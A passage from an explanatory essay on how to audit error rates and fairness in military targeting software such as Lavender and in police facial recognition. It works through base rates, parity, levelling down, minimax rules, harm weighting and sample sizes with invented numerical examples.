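| 20 women | 20 civilians | 20 civilians |
| Civilian share of the dead | 50% | 17% |

An auditor using these records would conclude that the army never kills a man by mistake and that everyone it kills by mistake is a woman. Software trained on the same records would learn to classify any man near a suspected fighter as a fighter, and it would score very well when tested against those records.

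Counting people as civilians unless they are identified as fighters also misleads. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported that an Israeli intelligence database of dead militants implied that at least 83% of the Palestinians killed in Gaza were civilians. If the database lists only militants whom the army could identify, the calculation counts every unidentified fighter as a civilian. *When Military Targeting of Hamas Combatants Was Misrepresented as Genocide* (2024) points out that for long periods neither side published figures for dead combatants, and that estimates of civilian deaths are disputed. An honest audit would have a third category for people whose status is unknown, and would report how the results change if all of them were fighters or all were civilians.

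### Why can't auditors copy the police tests?

Testers of police cameras used volunteers whose identities they knew, but in a war the status of most people is unknown. To estimate the true positive rate, an auditor would also need to study people the software did not flag. If Lavender missed 7,000 fighters among the 2.26 million people it did not flag, a random sample of 1,000 of them would include about three fighters. The auditor would have to investigate tens of thousands of people to estimate the rate with any confidence, in a place where asking questions is dangerous.

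The NSA avoided this work by assuming that random phone users were innocent. That assumption does little harm when couriers are extremely rare, but it would distort the results in Gaza. If 30,000 of the 2.3 million residents were fighters, a random sample of 100,000 would contain about 1,300 of them. If a system flagged half of them, about 650 correct flags would be recorded as false positives.

Results also go out of date quickly because the base rate changes as people flee. Suppose software with a 90% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate scans a district of 20,000 people.

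| | Fighters | Civilians | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fighting | 400 | 19,600 | 65% |
| After nine in ten civilians leave | 400 | 1,960 | 95% |
| If nine in ten fighters leave instead | 40 | 19,600 | 16% |

A check in the second week of a war is therefore weak evidence of precision in the sixth. The error rates can also change. Displaced people borrow phones and move repeatedly, and a book by the commander of Unit 8200 mentions frequent changes of phone and address as possible signs of militancy.

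Secrecy makes these problems worse. Armies have a good reason to hide which behaviour raises a score, since fighters would avoid it. That reason does not apply to the findings of an inquiry into a publicly known strike. Yet five months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released any findings, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026).

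### Should all civilians face the same risk of a mistake?

An army that overcame these obstacles could measure false positive rates among civilians. The argument for making those rates equal across groups is that all civilians are equally immune from attack. If drone software mistakes crutches for rifles and wrongly flags 2% of disabled civilians but 0.5% of others, disabled people have less of that immunity through no choice of their own. They also get nothing in return, whereas a resident searched by the police may live in a safer neighbourhood.

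The main objection is that risk in war depends on where people are and what the enemy does. In the next example, the software treats two communities identically in every town, wrongly flagging 0.5% of civilians near the front and 0.05% elsewhere.

| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians near the front | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Civilians elsewhere | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 410 | 140 |
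| False positive rate | 0.41% | 0.14% |

The army could achieve parity by wrongly flagging another 270 people in community B, but that would be monstrous, an extreme case of levelling down. It could also demand more evidence before attacking near the front. That would spare civilians, but doing so only where community A lives would give the enemy a reason to hide among its members. The officers who described Lavender said Hamas fighters travelled in ambulances. If so, Hamas shares the blame when software wrongly flags ambulance crews as fighters, but a paramedic does not lose protection because of what Hamas does.

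However, the risk civilians face because of where they live depends partly on the army, which chooses where to advance and how much evidence it needs in each place. Comparing civilians in the same town at the same stage of the fighting removes much of the effect of geography. If members of one ethnic group there are still flagged by mistake twice as often as their neighbours, the front line can't explain the difference.

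Parity also makes more sense for some traits than for others. It is a reasonable aim for disability, since a crutch is not evidence of fighting and better training images would probably reduce the gap by helping the people at greater risk. Ethnicity is harder where an armed group recruits from one community, because accurate evidence may then produce unequal errors. Parity makes little sense for sex. If nearly all fighters are men, innocent men will usually resemble fighters more than innocent women do, and an army should not start suspecting women on weak evidence to make the errors equal. It should still require the same probability that a person is a fighter before attacking a man or a woman.

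This fits the definition of military bias proposed in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), which counts skewed performance as bias when it leads to "unjustifiably different" behaviour towards social groups. Under this definition, as in discrimination law, a gap in false positive rates is a reason to ask for a justification.

### Are human analysts any better?

Defenders of targeting software say the alternative is a tired or angry person. One officer who used Lavender said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. People do make terrible mistakes without much help from AI. In August 2021, an American drone crew in Kabul followed an aid worker's car for hours, mistook his water containers for explosives, and killed him and nine members of his family.

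This is a fair argument against expecting software to be perfect, but nobody has published the figures needed to support it. An army would have to give analysts and software the same cases and compare their mistakes for each group. It would also have to count deaths, and the most important comparison is how many civilians die for the same military result. Suppose analysts nominate 500 targets a year and 10% are wrong, while software nominates 10,000 and 5% are wrong. The software has half the error rate but produces ten times as many mistaken targets. Albergotti similarly argues that automation in Iran could make deadly errors at scale even if each decision were better than a human one.

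### Tests that armies could run now

An army could test software that interprets images by copying the police trials. Volunteers of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups, some with wheelchairs or crutches, would walk past drones while carrying rifles, farm tools or nothing. Human analysts would judge the same footage to provide the missing benchmark. The footage must resemble the places where the army will fight. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a system trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe may do badly in the tropics, and that such failures are hard to detect. Testers should also try every threshold that officers may use under pressure.

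Phone records are harder to stage, but armies already know many civilians by name, including registered aid workers, journalists and hospital staff. An army could run its classifier on these people's existing records and count how many it flags. At Lavender's implied false positive rate of 0.16%, a list of 5,000 should produce about eight flags. If it produced 50, the army would know that the software flagged too many people who travel for humanitarian or medical work, without having to establish anyone else's status. The people on the list are not typical civilians, so the result would not apply to everyone, but such a test might have alerted the NSA that its software was flagging journalists.

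After strikes, reviewers should investigate a random sample, not only the cases that reach the news. If they examined 300 of the 13,000 Iranian targets and found no mistakes, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% were wrong, which could still mean up to 130 mistaken targets. Comparing small ethnic groups would take a much larger sample. Outside groups can help, as Airwars did by documenting the names and ages of the dead in Minab from public sources, but they can't see what the software recommended or which warnings officers ignored.

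That requires inspectors with security clearance and access to the scores, the thresholds and the targets that officers rejected. They could publish whether a system had passed without revealing how it works. According to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), US Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign, has responded to the Minab strike by tightening its procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence. Inspectors could start by running the February 27 target list through the new checks to see whether the school is still on it and count how many other targets the checks remove.

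## What has been proposed in place of parity and calibration?

An agency can equalize its error rates by making more mistakes about the group it used to treat better. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, and it is a major reason critics of parity have looked for other standards.

### Equality by detaining more innocent people

Suppose a court's risk tool scores 1,000 innocent people from each of two groups and recommends detaining 100 in group A and 200 in group B. An engineer then sets the software to equalize the false positive rates while losing as little accuracy as possible. Changing the decisions based on the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain such decisions.

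| Innocent people detained | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| After releasing 40 in B | 100 | 160 | 260 |
| After also detaining 60 more in A | 160 | 160 | 320 |

The last step does not help group B. Accuracy barely falls, because some of the extra people detained in group A are real offenders, but the court now jails more innocent people than it did before any adjustment for fairness.

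In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) found the same pattern when they ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits. The software narrowed the gaps between groups partly by making results worse for the better-treated group. Engineers usually report only the size of the gap, so readers can't see who was made worse off. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) also identified fairness constraints that left some subgroups significantly worse off.

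Governments also level down. After the attacks of September 2001, Britain allowed indefinite detention without trial of foreign terrorism suspects but not British ones. The House of Lords held in 2004 that this was discriminatory. Parliament then replaced detention with control orders, which could subject both groups to restrictions such as curfews and limits on contact. This gave foreign suspects somewhat more freedom and British suspects somewhat less, much as in the court example. Mittelstadt and colleagues write incorrectly that the government responded by extending indefinite detention to citizens.

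Defenders of parity can reply that unequal rates should be a warning sign, not a target, much as Hellman treats them as evidence of unfairness. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this use, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But an agency can note a warning and change nothing, so several proposals keep a binding numerical target that an agency can't meet by harming more people.

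### One watchlist, five settings

Suppose that in one month police cameras scan 100 wanted people on a watchlist and 100,000 people who are not on it, 80,000 of them from a majority group and 20,000 from a minority. The force can choose between five settings.

| Setting | False positive rate, majority | False positive rate, minority | False alerts, majority | False alerts, minority | Wanted people missed |
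|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.02% | 0.12% | 16 | 24 | 20 |
| Looser for the majority | 0.12% | 0.12% | 96 | 24 | 15 |
| Stricter for the minority | 0.02% | 0.02% | 16 | 4 | 26 |
| Stricter for everyone | 0.01% | 0.06% | 8 | 12 | 30 |
| Switched off | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Three settings have equal false positive rates across ethnic groups, but parity gives no reason to prefer the one with 20 false alerts to the one with 120. Setting a separate threshold for each group would probably be illegal in Britain, and the software would have to guess each passer-by's ethnicity. Better software might achieve equal rates with a single threshold.

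### A ceiling for every group

One proposal is a ceiling on how often a system may wrongly flag members of any group. This is a form of *minimum rate constraint*, Mittelstadt and colleagues' term for a rule that guarantees every group a certain level of performance. If at least 99.9% of the people in each group who are not on the watchlist must pass facial recognition cameras without being flagged, the false positive rate for each group can't exceed 1 in 1,000. According to the National Physical Laboratory, guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, suggests keeping the rate below this figure in most operations.

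The current setting fails because its rate for the minority is 0.12%. The force has to apply the ceiling to each group separately, because the overall rate is only 0.04% and would pass. Loosening the threshold for the majority would not help. Both stricter settings pass, but they miss 6 or 10 more wanted people, depending on the setting.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also suggest producing more false positives for disadvantaged groups and paying for the follow-up. This makes sense for cancer screening, where the follow-up is another scan. When the follow-up is a police stop, disadvantaged groups need fewer false positives.

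The main objection to a ceiling is that it permits any inequality beneath it. A system with rates of 0.09% for one group and 0.001% for another would pass, despite a ninetyfold gap. A ceiling of 1 in 1,000 can also still allow many false alerts in a large crowd. On one of the days that the National Physical Laboratory used for its video tests, an estimated 38,000 people passed the cameras on London's Oxford Street in eight hours. A rate at the ceiling would have meant 38 false alerts, or one every 13 minutes. The limit also applies to each scan rather than each person, so someone who walks past 500 times a year, with an independent 0.1% risk each time, has a 39% chance of at least one false alert.

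### Protecting the worst-off group

Another approach is to choose the setting with the lowest error rate for whichever group fares worst. Computer scientists call this *minimax*. It resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off.

If only false alerts count, the best choice under this rule is to switch the cameras off, so the rule needs a further condition, such as finding at least 70 of the 100 wanted people. The best choice is then the setting that is stricter for the minority, where the worst rate is 0.02%. If the law requires a single threshold, the best choice is the setting that is stricter for everyone, where the worst rate is 0.06%. Levelling down does not help, because the worst rate stays at 0.12%.

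But the rule ignores everyone outside the worst-off group. Under it, rates of 0.11% for both groups would rank above the current setting, although this change would wrongly flag two fewer people in the minority and 72 more in the majority. If there are many small groups, the highest measured rate may also be due to chance.

### Weighing errors by harm

Equalizing decision rates can hurt the people it is meant to help if nobody considers how the decisions affect them. Baumann and colleagues imagine a cancer drug with side effects twice as bad as a year of untreated disease. Patients benefit on average only if they have at least an even chance of avoiding the side effects. Minority patients are more likely to suffer them, so they receive the drug less often. To equalize treatment rates, the hospital would have to treat minority patients whom the drug is likely to harm.

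To apply this idea to the watchlist, the force has to decide how many false alerts are as bad as missing one wanted person. If the answer is five, the current setting scores 40 + 5 × 20 = 140. The best setting is the one with the lowest score.

| Missing one wanted person is as bad as | Best setting |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 0.27 false alerts | Switched off |
| 0.27 to 3.3 false alerts | Stricter for the minority |
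| 3.3 to 16 false alerts | Current |
| More than 16 false alerts | Looser for the majority |

The result depends entirely on the weight. A police force might be able to justify a weight of 20 when looking for murderers but struggle to justify 2 when looking for shoplifters, so it should use different weights for different offences. It should also publish the weights before the test, because otherwise it could choose them after seeing which setting they favour.

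The total also ignores who bears the harm. At a weight of 5, the current setting is best even though innocent members of the minority face six times the risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel favour a single threshold based on costs and benefits, but concede that this may be wrong when decisions have large effects beyond the individual. For example, if repeated stops damage a minority's trust in the police, the force could count each false alert in that group twice. The current setting would then be best only at weights above 6.7.

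### Four choices behind every rule

Baumann and colleagues argue that the usual fairness criteria are special cases of distributive justice, the branch of philosophy about who should get what. Each criterion combines four choices: how much each outcome benefits or harms a person, which groups to compare, who within those groups has an equal claim, and what distribution is just.

The calculation assigns a value to each of the four possible outcomes and averages the values over the people in a group who have equal claims. The resulting rule depends on the values chosen and on who has a claim. If a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, and only people who are not on the watchlist have a claim, the average is the false positive rate.

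| Rule | Harm counted | Who has an equal claim | Just distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag-rate parity | Any flag | Everyone scanned | Equal averages |
| Equal false positive rates | Any flag | People not on the watchlist | Equal averages |
| Equal precision | A wrong flag | Everyone flagged | Equal averages |
| Ceiling | Any flag | People not on the watchlist | No group above the limit |
| Minimax | Any flag | People not on the watchlist | Lowest possible average for the worst-off group |

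Suppose the force chooses the setting that is stricter for the minority, so that both groups have a false positive rate of 0.02%. After a false alert, officers hold members of the minority for 20 minutes on average and everyone else for 10. If harm is measured in minutes held, the minority suffers twice as much per person. Equal false positive rates mean equal harm only if a false alert does the same damage in each group.

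The framework doesn't determine which choices the force should make. Baumann and colleagues admit that it is hard to put values on outcomes and that averages can hide differences within a group, for example if nearly all the false alerts fall on young men. They also leave out theories such as Robert Nozick's, which judge a distribution by how it came about. This omission matters a great deal for coercive powers, because someone the police detain without grounds has a complaint even if the police spread such detentions evenly.

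### How a large gap can count as fair

The National Physical Laboratory calls a system "equitable" if it meets any one of three conditions: its performance doesn't vary between groups, the variation isn't statistically significant, or the variation has no real consequence for the people affected. A difference is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Whether a difference is significant depends heavily on how many people take part in the test.

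| Volunteers in each group | Wrongly flagged, group A | Wrongly flagged, group B | Probability of such a gap by chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 (100%) | 10% | Equitable |
| 50 | 0 | 3 (6%) | 24% | Equitable |
| 100 | 0 | 6 (6%) | 3% | Significant gap |

*Probabilities from Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples.*

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses the term "no-power zone" for groups too small to reveal discrimination, however large the gap. With three volunteers in each group, for example, a system that flags everyone in one group and nobody in the other still passes. Auditors who divide people by race, sex and age at once soon end up with very small groups, a problem that *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also discusses.

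The Essex software passed the National Physical Laboratory's test at a threshold of 55, where only three volunteers triggered false alerts. At a threshold of 40, the same test produced false positive rates of 7.0% for Black volunteers and 0.3% for white ones, a highly significant gap. Given that gap and how few volunteers triggered false alerts at 55, the software's fairness at 55 is better described as unknown.

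In *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) advise auditors to calculate beforehand how many people they need from each group. A tester would need about 11,000 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 0.02% and 0.12% in the invented watchlist. The laboratory had 111 Black volunteers and 168 white ones.

Huang and Hooker (2026), writing about insurance in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, propose reversing the burden of proof. They argue that "significance testing cannot provide positive evidence of fairness". Instead, the regulator first sets a tolerable gap. A company passes only if the whole range of gaps compatible with the data is tolerable, and fails only if the whole range is intolerable. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information". A company therefore can't fail over a trivial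 gap just because a huge sample makes it statistically significant.

The same logic works for a ceiling on the false alert rate. If a tester scans 1,000 people from the minority without a false alert, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, so the verdict on a ceiling of 0.1% would be insufficient information. A pass would take about 3,000 people without a false alert. If false alerts grow in proportion to the watchlist, as the laboratory assumes, 300 people would be enough with a watchlist ten times as long. Even that may be impractical for very small minorities, and someone would still have to decide whether the police may use a system that nobody has shown to be fair.

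The laboratory's condition about consequences is more sensible than its condition about significance, because it depends on what happens to people. The laboratory notes that a false alert can even affect a person on the watchlist who was never there, by recording them as present at the scene.

### Measuring the whole practice

Some proposals would measure everything from the choice of location to the end of the stop. Even if the software has a false positive rate of 0.02% for both the majority and the minority, innocent people from the minority are more likely to be stopped if the police park their vans mostly in minority neighbourhoods and officers are more likely to act on an alert for someone from the minority.

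| Per 100,000 residents in a year | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 500,000 | 2,000,000 |
| False alerts | 100 | 400 |
| Stops after a false alert | 50 | 320 |
| Minutes held | 500 | 6,400 |

An audit of the software would find perfect parity, but minority residents lose almost 13 times as much time to wrongful stops as other residents. Based on the table, moving the vans so that each group is scanned equally often would reduce that ratio to 3.2, and training officers to respond to alerts the same way for every group would remove the remaining disparity.

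The main objection is that the police would have to record the ethnicity of everyone they scan, which would add to the surveillance. They could instead survey a sample of passers-by and record ethnicity only for stops. A single total for the whole practice can also mislead if the police scan one area more often at its residents' request.

*Redress* means putting things right for people who were wrongly flagged, for example with an explanation, a corrected record and compensation. An auditor could compare how many people in each group receive it and how long they wait. A fixed payment would also give the police a financial reason to avoid false positives, as banks already have. At £100 for each wrongful stop, the current setting would cost the force up to £4,000 a month, and the setting that is stricter for the minority would cost half as much. But money can't undo the gravest mistakes, people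 can't claim for a search they never hear about, and a wealthy agency might keep paying without changing what it does.

The remaining option is to refuse to deploy the system, or to suspend it until it improves. Mittelstadt and colleagues think temporary levelling down can be justified as pressure for change. They cite a county in Oregon that stopped issuing any marriage licences during a dispute over same-sex marriage. Suspending a camera system is a much better way to apply such pressure than loosening its threshold for the majority, because it causes no wrongful stops.

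The objection to refusal is that wanted people stay free and officers return to methods that also produce errors. The invented watchlist example was based on the assumption that police without cameras would find nobody. If officers on foot would find 30 of the wanted people and wrongly stop 60 others, the cameras' current setting would be better on both counts, with 80 found and at most 40 wrongly stopped. If officers would find 70 and wrongly stop 10, using the cameras would mean 10 more wanted people found and up to 30 more wrongful stops. Neither of the laboratory's reports compares the software with officers working without it.
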